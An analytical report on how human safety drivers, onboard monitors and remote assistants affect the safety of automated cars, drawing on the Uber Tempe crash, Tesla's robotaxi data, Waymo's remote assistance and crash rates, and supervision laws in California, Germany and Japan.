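Uber's software switched off the Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever the software was driving. Uber and Volvo considered Uber's system incompatible with Volvo's because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system switched on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and direction. The simulated car avoided her in 17, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, and it had an interest in a good result. But Thatcham Research in Britain recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and a standard car of the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

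Uber accepted a higher p, the rate of dangerous failures without a supervisor, because a supervisor was there. It could hardly have sent an empty car onto public roads with software that waited a second before emergency braking. Comparing the crash with what the same software would have done in an empty car therefore understates the harm of relying on the safety driver.

Within nine months, Uber removed much of this risk by engineering safeguards where it had previously relied on the safety driver. It fixed the radar problem, left Volvo's braking on, dropped the one-second delay and allowed hard braking to make a crash less severe. It reported no increase in false alarms, although it was now testing at no more than 25 mph. In Uber's own simulation, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

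### How long an attentive driver would have had

The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. The lower figure is measured from when the car came out of a curve, 3.9 seconds before impact, because drivers in a curve seldom look beyond their own lane. The higher figure is measured from when the radar first detected her.

These estimates seem slightly too short. The NTSB appears to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds that the car needed to stop from the time left before impact. But a car braking to a halt covers only half the distance that it would cover in the same time without braking. With the grip that police measured on that road, the car would have stopped from 44 mph in about 21 metres, a distance it covered in 1.1 seconds without braking. An attentive driver would therefore have had nearly a second more than the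 NTSB calculated. Vasquez looked up at about the last moment when instant full braking could have stopped the car in time.

Volvo's warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, leaving about 1.4 seconds to start braking. That might be enough for someone watching the road with a foot over the brake, as Uber's rules required, but it is much less likely to be enough for someone watching a television show. The automatic braking would therefore have mattered more than the warning.

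### The driver and the company

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the software because she was distracted by her phone. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers and lack of measures against automation complacency, all resulting from an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

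This ranking is in some tension with the NTSB's own statements that prolonged distraction is "a typical effect of automation complacency" and that humans are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. If so, Uber should have expected some drivers to stop watching, and a design that depended on their attention was likely to fail eventually. But streaming a programme for a whole trip is a deliberate breach of the rules, unlike the gradual loss of vigilance that affects a conscientious person.

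About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. The second person had sat in the passenger seat and noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet for the driver and used the change to put more cars on the road. The NTSB found that cutting the second person removed a safeguard and gave the remaining driver more to do.

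A second person might not have seen Herzberg in time, since much of that person's job was on a screen. In the experiment by Skitka and colleagues, pairs of students did no better than individuals at catching an automated aid's mistakes. But Vasquez probably would not have watched a programme with a colleague sitting beside her, and preventing that kind of distraction may have been the more valuable benefit of having a second person in the car.

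Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which carries a minimum of one year in prison. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment instead, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday (2023). ABC15 reported that the plea agreement would reduce the offence to a misdemeanour if she met the conditions of her probation.

### Errors that a safety driver can catch

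About 19 minutes before the crash, on the same trip, the software alerted Vasquez that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. She failed to take over before the car hit Herzberg, when it did not prompt her to. Even if the car had alerted her when Volvo's system would have, a three-second response would have been too slow to prevent the crash.

Waiting for the software to act also leaves the driver less time to intervene. Uber expected its drivers to intervene in an emergency only when a collision was imminent, because engineers learn little from a test in which the driver brakes for every pedestrian. Suppose a car travelling at 44 mph normally brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared. It would start to brake about 65 metres, or 3.3 seconds, from an obstacle. Full braking could still stop it in time until it was 1.1 seconds away. A driver who waits to see whether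 the car will brake therefore has 2.2 seconds to notice that it hasn't, decide to act and press the pedal.

Only some attentive drivers will manage this, and nobody can while looking elsewhere. If another car hides the pedestrian until 1.5 seconds before impact, a person has almost no time to respond, and good automatic braking is the only realistic protection.

A safety driver is much more useful when an error develops slowly and visibly. A car may stop in a junction, follow the wrong lane markings towards a closed road, or set off down the wrong side of an empty street. Passengers filmed Tesla's robotaxis driving on the wrong side of the road within weeks of their launch. The driver may have five or ten seconds to intervene, and can see from the car's behaviour that something is wrong without guessing how it has classified an object.

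A safety driver can have too little time to react even at low speed. A car reversing at 6 mph covers 2.7 metres a second and would hit a post one metre away in less than 0.4 seconds. The driver may therefore fail to prevent a scrape in a car park but still stop a car heading for a road closure at 30 mph.

### Attention among trained drivers

Vasquez had taken Uber's training course, which lasted at least three weeks and included exercises with motorised dummies that crossed the road like jaywalkers. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving and had received a bonus for her work in late 2017. She and her colleagues told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers.

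She was not the only safety driver to use a phone. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 drivers breaking its phone rule and dismissed nine of them. Every car had a camera, but Uber seldom checked the recordings, and usually did so only after someone reported a colleague. The true number was therefore probably higher, but without random checks nobody can tell what share of drivers broke the rule.

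Experiments can measure attention more systematically, but their tasks often differ from a safety driver's. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) had people in a driving simulator take over in nine scenarios, combining three levels of traffic with three tasks unrelated to driving. It measured how fast they reacted and how well they drove afterwards. But in conditionally automated driving, people may do something else until the car requests a takeover, whereas a safety driver has to watch the road all the time and may get no request.

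*When Context Dominates* (2026) varied the distraction and the kind of hazard, and recorded drivers' heart rate, skin conductance, brain activity, steering and braking. Its introduction cites evidence that drivers take over more slowly after long passive monitoring, in line with Bainbridge's argument.

The experiment in *Ozone* (2026) is the most relevant to the Tempe crash. Ten drivers faced ten emergencies in a simulator, such as sudden braking by the car ahead, with and without a display that highlighted hazards they might have missed. A model estimated which hazards those were, using an eye tracker that followed the drivers' gaze. In Tempe, Uber's software detected an object 5.6 seconds before impact, so such a display could have highlighted it then, even though the software could not classify it. The difficulty would be deciding how many uncertain objects to highlight, because a driver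 who sees dozens of false warnings in an hour will start to ignore them. The display would also need to make a sound to help a driver who is looking at a phone.

After the crash in Tempe, Uber installed a camera system that tracked the driver's eyes, sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also put a second person back in each car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, with a break after two. These measures directly address the failures in Tempe, but their effect on accidents is unknown. By late 2019 Uber was testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, which could not have shown whether they reduced accidents.

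### Owners who supervise their own cars

Millions of ordinary drivers also supervise automation when they use driver assistance that steers and controls speed but needs constant monitoring. The NTSB found that inattention and overreliance on automation were among the causes of crashes in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in 2018. After the Williston crash, it asked six manufacturers to find better ways to detect and alert inattentive drivers. Warnings alone may not be enough. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) reports that drivers in two fatal Tesla crashes failed to stay attentive despite receiving warnings.

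Unlike owners, safety drivers are trained to catch software errors, work limited hours, and can be dismissed by an employer who checks the recordings, at least in a well-run company. They also know that the software is unfinished. But they may drive the same loop for hours with nowhere to go, while an owner supervises for perhaps half an hour on the way to work. Vasquez's trip suggests that the advantages of paid staff depend heavily on whether the employer uses them.

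Counts of owners' crashes are rising but are hard to interpret. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counted 950 crashes with airbags deployed in Teslas using driver assistance between January and September 2026. That is about 2.7 times as many as a year earlier, but a crash rate can't be calculated without the miles driven, and a growing share of those miles were in cities. Late reporting can also distort such comparisons. In August 2025, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, opened an audit of Tesla because many of its crash reports had arrived months after the crashes (NHTSA, 2025). Tesla blamed a data collection fault that it said it had fixed.

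### Interventions that prevented accidents

Uber's record before the Tempe crash gives some indirect evidence that safety drivers help. Its cars had covered the route of the crash about 50,000 times, in a city where drivers routinely met jaywalkers, with software that did not account for them. Yet in the 37 crashes and other incidents that Uber recorded between September 2016 and the crash, no car in autonomous mode hit a pedestrian. In 33 of them, another vehicle struck the Uber car.

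Safety drivers probably prevented some collisions with pedestrians, but collisions may also have been avoided for other reasons. The software could still predict a jaywalker's path if it classified the person correctly and continuously, and pedestrians usually get out of the way. One of the 37 incidents shows how hard it can be to judge an intervention. When an oncoming vehicle entered the test car's lane, the safety driver steered away and hit a parked car. A simple count would record this as an accident caused by the safety driver, who may have prevented a much worse one.

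Uber had the means to investigate this. After each takeover, the tablet prompted the driver to mark it as "critical", meaning potentially hazardous, or as odd but harmless behaviour. Engineers could replay the critical takeovers without the driver's input. They could run many variations of each, because nobody knows exactly what other road users would have done.

In an invented example, drivers mark 200 takeovers as critical, and on average 5% of the simulated variations end in a crash, so the drivers would have prevented about ten crashes. If two other software failures ended in crashes because the driver did not act in time, q, the share of dangerous failures that drivers catch, would be ten out of twelve, or 83%. This estimate depends on the simulation's assumptions. Volvo assumed that Herzberg would keep walking in a straight line at a constant speed, but a person who sees a car coming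 may stop, run or turn back. Companies also choose which simulations to publish, so an outside body would have to check both the assumptions and which takeovers were included.

### Tesla's monitors in Austin

Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with a safety monitor aboard each car. The monitor sat in the front passenger seat, according to *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows* (Jacobs, 2026). A monitor there has no pedals, and so is in a worse position than Vasquez was to deal with a pedestrian two seconds away.

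Tesla began carrying passengers without a monitor on 22 January 2026. In March it still had only one such car on the road at a time, in a small part of Austin, Electrek (2026) reported. By 18 October its cars had covered more than 3.1 million miles without a monitor, two-thirds of them in Austin, according to Tesla figures in TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026). California law still required a safety driver at the wheel.

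Comparing crash rates with and without monitors is difficult because sources disagree about the mileage. Electrek, reading from a chart in Tesla's accounts, put the cars with monitors at about 500,000 miles by November 2025. Fortune (2026) gave about 700,000 for the same date and an estimated 800,000 by mid-January. CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* (2026) reported 14 crashes by mid-January. Motorhead counted 24 crashes in nearly 2 million miles driven without a monitor up to the end of September.

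| Cars and period | Miles | Crashes | Per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a monitor, to November 2025 (Electrek's mileage) | 500,000 | 9 | 18 |
| With a monitor, to November 2025 (Fortune's mileage) | 700,000 | 9 | 13 |
| With a monitor, to mid-January 2026 | 800,000 | 14 | 18 |
| Without a monitor, January to September 2026 | 2,000,000 | 24 | 12 |

In the last two rows, cars without a monitor crashed about 30% less often per mile. If crashes occur independently, the 95% margin of error runs from about 65% less often to about 40% more often, so chance could explain the difference. Tesla also started running cars without monitors in a small area it had chosen itself, and it had updated its software in the meantime, so it would be wrong to conclude that the monitors caused crashes.

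Even the trend among cars without monitors depends on the mileage. Motorhead described a surge from three crashes in July to nine in August and six in September. But *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) reports that Tesla had claimed only about 380,000 miles without a monitor by late July. The fleet must therefore have driven around 1.5 million miles in August and September, and the crash rate fell from roughly 20 per million miles to roughly 10. With so few crashes, that decrease could also be due to chance.

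### What the crash reports contain

For almost a year Tesla redacted the description of every robotaxi crash as confidential. In May 2026 it released the descriptions of 17 crashes, most of which were not the software's fault, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes*. The average speed was 5.9 mph (EVWire), and the median speed in all 43 reports up to September was about 1 mph, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. In one crash, in June 2026, a robotaxi was waiting at a red light when an SUV changing lanes hit another car and then the robotaxi (Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*), which no monitor could have prevented.

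Fortune compared the robotaxis' rate of one crash every 57,000 miles with Tesla's figure of one minor collision every 229,000 miles for ordinary drivers. The comparison is unfair to the robotaxis if ordinary drivers rarely report bumps at walking pace. Tesla's claims are also too favourable. Its October report listed no injuries in robotaxis running without a monitor, but a passenger in Dallas said they sought medical care after one drove over a pothole at about 29 mph in September (The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*).

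Some crashes happened because a person took over. In July 2025 a monitor asked for help, and a remote operator drove the car up a kerb and into a metal fence. In January 2026 another remote operator hit a construction barricade at about 9 mph. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that a monitor was behind the wheel in both cases, which conflicts with Jacobs's account of where monitors sat. Motorhead found five crashes that happened while a remote operator was driving, and in at least four the car had already stopped or could not continue by itself. Those crashes make up about a tenth of the total. They probably count towards h, the accidents that supervisors cause, because the car would otherwise have stayed where it was, although a car stuck in traffic can also cause an accident.

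Crashes of Tesla's newer Cybercab show how a simple comparison of supervised and driverless cars can mislead. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) counted eight crashes in the first two months of service. According to Soha's *Taxi tự lái Cybercab của Tesla đâm va 8 lần* (2026), four involved cars in driverless service, all at under 5 mph, and four involved test cars with a supervising driver at the wheel, one of them travelling at 53 mph on a motorway in Philadelphia. Both crashes with injuries were in the supervised group, as Webtekno noted, but those cars were also going much faster. Tesla redacted the descriptions of all four supervised crashes, so outsiders cannot tell whether the drivers had time to act.

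### What it would take to measure the monitors' effect

Monitors can prevent only some of the crashes in these reports, which makes their effect hard to detect. Suppose robotaxis without monitors have 12 crashes per million miles, eight of them entirely the fault of other drivers, and monitors would prevent half of the other four. The rate with monitors would be ten. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, Tesla would need more than 40 million miles with monitors and as many without. In December 2026 it claimed 10 million autonomous miles in total, and Kothari noted in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether these included supervised driving.

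The two groups of cars would also need to use the same software on the same streets. Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service* cautions that how a car performs with a safety driver may not predict how it performs without one.

Tesla could get an answer sooner by counting only crashes its software caused and by replaying the occasions when monitors stopped the car. It would learn more about what the monitors prevented from a few hundred replays than from several million more miles of minor bumps. The replays would also show how much warning the monitors had each time, and so whether a person in the passenger seat was catching urgent failures or mostly slow ones.

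## Driverless cars with remote assistance

Waymo, a sister company of Google, carries passengers in cars with no safety driver or monitor aboard. Remote assistants help when the software requests it, but nobody is required to watch the trip. According to Waymo, its cars had driven more than 270 million miles this way by the end of June 2026. That is by far the longest record of cars driving without a supervisor aboard, although it includes any trips on which remote assistants helped.

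### How a car gets help

When Waymo's software detects an ambiguous situation, it sends a question to a free remote assistance agent who has trained for that type of request. The agent usually answers within seconds, then returns to a pool to wait for the next request, which may come from any car in the fleet. Waymo described this process in a letter of 17 February 2026, which the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) published with other companies' replies.

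Some requests are for simple checks, such as whether a car is clean, while others are for a path around an obstacle. The software keeps driving while it waits and resolves most requests before an agent replies. It can also reject the agent's answer. In one of Waymo's examples, a car delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter that path.

Like passive operators in a ship control centre, remote assistance agents cannot catch a failure the software does not detect. Waymo says remote assistance is not meant to help a car avoid a collision.

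In February 2026 about 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about 43 cars per agent, whereas most remote operations centres for ships have one operator per vessel. About half of the agents work in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in two cities in the Philippines. A more experienced team, based entirely in the United States, deals with collisions, the police and towing.

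Waymo and the six other companies that Senator Edward J. Markey questioned will not disclose how often their cars request remote assistance, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Waymo calls the number a trade secret and argues that it is a poor measure of performance because many requests need no answer.

Waymo's staffing sets a rough upper limit on how many answers its agents can give. Seventy agents working around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, during which the cars make about 400,000 trips, or 34 trips per agent-hour. If each answer took 30 seconds and agents never paused, they could give at most three or four answers per trip. The true number must be well below that, but it could still be one every trip or one every hundred trips. A regulator would need to know which, because an agent who makes one mistake in 10,000 answers would do a hundred times as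 much harm at the higher rate.

Remote assistance agents must hold a driving licence, though not necessarily an American one, and retrain every six months. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited the programme and confirmed that it followed the industry's recommended practice. Such an audit can show that agents receive training, but it doesn't measure how often they give wrong answers.

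### Advice and remote driving

Tesla allows its remote staff to drive its cars, which it described as a last resort in a letter of 26 March 2026, published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. An operator can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. This lets Tesla move a stuck car without sending anybody to it. The speed limit does not prevent every crash. In January 2026, a Tesla remote operator drove a car into a construction barricade at about 9 mph.

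Remote driving is much more sensitive than remote assistance to delays in the data link. Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for those abroad. A car at 25 mph travels 2.8 metres in 250 milliseconds, and a remote driver would face that delay twice, once before seeing a hazard and again before the brakes responded. An agent who suggests a path does not have to time the manoeuvre, because the software in the car decides when it is safe to move.

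Markey's report cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established what delay would be dangerous for remote assistance. Its criticism of Waymo's overseas staff is therefore weaker on delay than on the staff's knowledge of American road rules.

Waymo's service comes close to remote driving in one situation. If a car stops in a lane of a fast road, an agent can prompt it to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, agents had used this tool only in training.

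Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that the important question is whether the car and its remote assistant are acceptably safe together. This is clearly right for accident rates, because Waymo's crash figures reflect the accidents that remote assistants helped to prevent or cause. The figures therefore measure the car and assistant together, not the software alone.

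### Crashes per mile

The most useful outside study is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. It compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same cities from 2021 to 2024, excluding motorways. The study is a preprint and has not yet been peer reviewed.

Comparing raw crash counts for Waymo and human drivers would be unfair to Waymo. Until 2025, companies had to report even trivial contact to the federal regulator, NHTSA, while human drivers fail to report about half of their crashes to the police. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving automated cars from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. They counted 159 as reportable or possibly reportable. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with nobody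 at the wheel, which had driven about 50 million miles.

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo, injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers, injury crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 0.25 | 1.33 |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 0.31 | 1.27 |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 0.39 | 1.73 |
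| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 0 | 1.42 |
| All four | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.28 | 1.49 |

Overall, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers (95% confidence interval, 60% to 75% lower). The two crashes in Austin are too few to support any conclusion. In San Francisco the rate was only 35% lower, which may partly reflect how the police there record crashes. More than half of the recorded human crashes in San Francisco involved an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix, so the San Francisco records probably omit many minor crashes. Waymo's injury crash rate was lower by similar amounts in the two cities, 76% and 81%.

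Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often per mile than human drivers did, and had 85% fewer single-vehicle crashes. Other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars about 40% less often, although chance could explain that difference. Crashes with cyclists were about as frequent as for human drivers, but there were only three.

Judging which crashes to count is the weakest step, because it relies on crash descriptions that the companies write. But even if Teoh and colleagues had missed as many Waymo crashes as they counted, Waymo's rate would still be 37% lower than that of human drivers.

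Differences in the kind of road are harder to correct for. Almost half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo's cars may have done more of their driving on slow streets, but nobody has published the mileage needed to check.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) avoids the need for mileage data by comparing the mix of crash types for driverless cars from all companies with the mix for human drivers. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one car turns across another's path made up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the driverless car hit the vehicle ahead about once for every eight times another vehicle hit it from behind. This comparison cannot show that driverless cars crash less often overall, but its results fit the pattern Teoh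 and colleagues found.

Jang also found signs that the companies describe crashes in ways that favour their own cars. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle. An AI model given only the descriptions identified the automated car as the striking vehicle in seven of these crashes. Human readers may be harder to mislead, but Teoh and colleagues relied on the same kind of text to decide which vehicle struck the other.

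### Injuries and deaths

Waymo's more recent figures compare its cars with a benchmark for average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. Waymo gives the percentage reduction in crashes and the number avoided up to June 2026. The other two columns are calculated from those figures.

| Outcome | Reduction | Fewer crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
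| Any injury | 82% | 841 | about 1,026 | about 185 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 82% | 357 | about 435 | about 78 |
| Serious injury or death | 95% | 55 | about 58 | about 3 |

Because there were only about three serious crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from roughly 85% to 99%, allowing for chance alone. Even the low end is a large reduction, provided that the benchmark is right. Waymo's own researchers developed the method, and Quartz (2026) reports that the research behind the figures was peer reviewed. Quartz also notes analysts' objection that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

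Insurance claims provide evidence that does not depend on crash descriptions. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million miles in which driverless cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. Compared with recent human-driven cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked on the study with Waymo, so this evidence is not fully independent either.

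Driverless cars also have lower injury rates partly because many of them are empty, which is not evidence of better driving. In the IIHS study, 31 of Waymo's 64 cars had nobody inside, and those crashes led to injuries much less often. If all the cars had carried passengers and been as likely to have an injury crash as the occupied ones were, Waymo's injury rate would have been about 74% lower than that of human drivers instead of 81%.

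Waymo's cars had no fatal crashes in the IIHS study, but this is weak evidence that they have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Human drivers were involved in about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles, or about one per 50 million miles. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one in three chance of having none over that distance.

### What a person aboard could add

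All of these studies compare Waymo's cars with human drivers. None compares the same software with and without a safety driver, so a finding that the software crashes less than people does not show whether adding a safety driver would reduce crashes further. The human benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, and a trained safety driver would probably do better than that average.

Waymo's supervised cars had 25 of the company's 89 reportable crashes in the study period. Their crash rate can't be compared directly with that of the driverless cars because Waymo publishes only its driverless mileage. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report both kinds of mileage every month. Even with those figures, a comparison would have to account for Waymo's use of safety drivers mainly for new software and new cities.

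An earlier IIHS study (2017) found that Google's self-driving cars, which then had test drivers aboard, crashed 64% less often than human drivers. The 68% reduction for driverless cars is almost the same, but those cars had years more software development, which could have made up for removing the driver.

The crash reports give a rough upper limit on how much a person aboard could help. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was the main contributor in five of the 64 driverless crashes and possibly in five more. A supervisor who prevented all ten without causing any others would reduce the crash rate from 1.28 to 1.08 per million miles, or by 16%. A very alert driver might also have avoided some of the other crashes, but the Waymo car was standing still in 28 of the 64.

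Supervisors would do net harm if they prevented those ten crashes but caused more than one new crash for every five million miles. Human drivers crash about 20 times as often as that. A supervisor who rarely touches the controls would cause far fewer crashes than someone driving all day, but nobody has measured how many fewer. The calculation also assumes that Waymo's cars continue to drive as well on new kinds of road. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the company suspended motorway driving that year after its cars drove through construction zones at speed.

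### A wrong answer in Austin

Crash statistics don't include a car illegally passing a school bus unless it hits somebody. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote agent the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles passed the bus illegally, and nobody was hurt. These findings are preliminary.

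The software was right to stop and ask. If the car would have remained stopped without the agent's answer, the agent turned a safe stop into a violation, and the mistake counts toward h, the term for harm that a supervisor causes. But Waymo's software often resolves its questions without help, so the car might have driven on anyway.

The case also shows a limit to the companies' assurance that their software will reject dangerous advice. A car can reject a path if its sensors detect a cyclist there, but it has much less basis for rejecting an answer about a fact it could not establish itself. Markey's report cites the incident as evidence against the companies' assurances, and the criticism is justified for this kind of question.

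The report also examines whether a slow connection or the lack of an American licence was to blame. A slow connection seems an unlikely cause because the bus was standing still with its stop arms out, so a picture a fraction of a second old would have shown much the same scene. The lack of a licence also seems unlikely because the agent was in Michigan, not the Philippines.

Waymo could reduce such errors by having the car stay stopped unless two agents independently agreed that a bus was not loading. A needless wait behind a parked bus does far less harm than hitting a child. But if glare or a poor camera angle misled both agents, the second agent would add little protection.

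Better software would help more. Waymo had already recalled 3,067 cars in December 2025 to update how they behave around school buses, but Koopman notes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall did not fully solve the problem. Federal investigators looked into another case from 25 March 2026, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026).

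Remote assistance can do even less about a sudden hazard. In Santa Monica, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but still hit a child, who reported minor injuries. No remote agent could have read and answered a question from the car in time to prevent the collision. According to the NTSB, the agent called the emergency number afterwards and later directed the car to the kerb.

### When many cars need help at once

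In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's software can treat a junction with failed lights as a four-way stop, but some cars sent a confirmation request to a remote agent before going ahead. So many requests arrived together that the agents fell behind, and stationary cars added to the congestion.

A person in each car could have driven on without waiting. With shared agents, the delay depends on how many cars request help at the same time. Suppose that 1,000 cars send requests within a minute and each answer takes 20 seconds (the numbers of cars and seconds are invented). If 70 agents were all free, they could answer 210 requests a minute, so the last car would wait almost five minutes. On an ordinary day, the same agents might answer nearly every request at once. A storm would cause the same problem for someone supervising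 several ships.

Hiring more agents would shorten the queue. Waymo could eliminate it by letting the software cross junctions where the traffic lights are out without confirmation, but agents would no longer catch the software's mistakes there. Whether this would improve safety depends on how often agents correct the software at such junctions, which Waymo could find out from its logs.

### Cars in the way of emergency crews

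On 8 July 2026, NHTSA wrote to developers of driverless cars that it had found "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency crews. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes and blocked ambulances and firefighters, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026). NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, told Bloomberg that crews do not bring extra people to drive such cars away.

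A person at the wheel could often move the car within seconds, by following a firefighter's wave or driving onto a pavement that the software would avoid. A remote agent first has to learn about the problem, then find a path that the software will accept. If the car has broken down or lost its connection, somebody must go to it. Conklin (2026) wrote on behalf of California's cities, in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, that companies had no legal duty to send help to the scene, which could leave local crews to deal with the car.

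This is the strongest argument in Waymo's record for having a person aboard, because that person could help without having to notice a danger within a second or two. The size of the benefit is unknown, because the incidents do not show how often driverless cars block fire engines, and human drivers block them too. To compare the two, a city would need to count the emergency scenes that driverless cars encountered and measure how long the cars delayed the crews.

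### California's SB 1246

California's SB 1246 regulates remote staff and requires help on the ground rather than a person in each car. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2028.

Some duties already apply. Since July 2026, companies have had to answer an emergency telephone line within 30 seconds and fit their cars with two-way voice equipment. When officials send an electronic message closing off an area, the company must direct its cars to leave or avoid it within two minutes. The new law adds several requirements, according to Legal 500 and CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026):

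- Remote drivers must be in the United States and hold a licence valid in California.
- Companies must have enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions that may occur at once.
- When a car crashes, blocks traffic or needs help at the scene, the company must immediately send a local incident technician who can drive or tow it away.
- If a failure affects the whole fleet, the company must tell local authorities where its cars are, and send technicians to those it cannot move remotely.
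- Companies must give the state quarterly records of incidents and response times, and the state must publish summaries.

The location rule would not have prevented the mistake in Austin, even if Texas had had the same law, because it applies only to remote drivers. The agent was giving advice, and was already in the United States. An earlier version of the bill also covered remote assistants, according to the office of Senator Dave Cortese, the bill's author. The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected that the two jobs are too different for the same requirements. The objection is fair about delay, but the Austin case shows that an adviser can also put people at risk. Testing how accurately agents read road scenes would address that risk more directly than restricting where they work.

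The capacity rule comes closest to addressing the problem in the San Francisco power cut, but if it covers only the data link, it will not shorten a queue for agents. GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), a bill tracker's summary, lists a minimum of one remote worker for every three cars. That minimum does not appear in CalMatters' digest of the enacted law and probably comes from an earlier draft. For a fleet of 3,000 cars, it would have meant 1,000 people on duty instead of 70. Most would have had nothing to do on a normal day, and even 1,000 people could not have answered 3,000 cars at once.

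The technicians could shorten many of the blockages that emergency crews complain about, but they cannot prevent them. The state has until July 2028 to set guidelines for how fast the technicians must arrive. According to *No Driver, No Oversight?*, from the Office of Senator Dave Cortese, an earlier aim was a guaranteed contact at the scene within ten minutes. The law's penalty of up to $10,000 per car applies only when a car blocks an emergency operation for more than 30 minutes, so a company would pay nothing under that provision for delaying an ambulance by 20 minutes, even though such a delay could be fatal.

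The quarterly records may be the most valuable part, because they would show how long companies take to clear a blocked road and whether those with more technicians or remote staff do it faster. Comparing companies would also require the number of miles each one drove.

### Supervision rules in Germany and Japan

Germany has allowed driverless cars in approved areas since 2021, under an amendment to its Road Traffic Act. The Act requires "technical supervision" by a person who can switch off the automated driving and approve manoeuvres the car proposes. The supervisor may work remotely and does not have to watch the car continuously, so the car must be able to reach a safe stop by itself.

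This gives a named person clearer responsibility than an agent in a pool has, but it might not have changed the outcome in Austin. A supervisor could misread the picture, as the agent did when answering "No", and approve the manoeuvre. Switching off the automated driving would also not clear a path for an ambulance, because the car would stay where it was.

Japan's Road Traffic Act has allowed driverless services since April 2023 if the operator has a permit and appoints a supervisor, who may be aboard or watch remotely. After a crash, the operator must send someone to the scene. Like California's technicians, that person would help with a damaged car in the road. During a citywide power cut, a remote supervisor responsible for many cars could face a queue like the one Waymo's agents faced.

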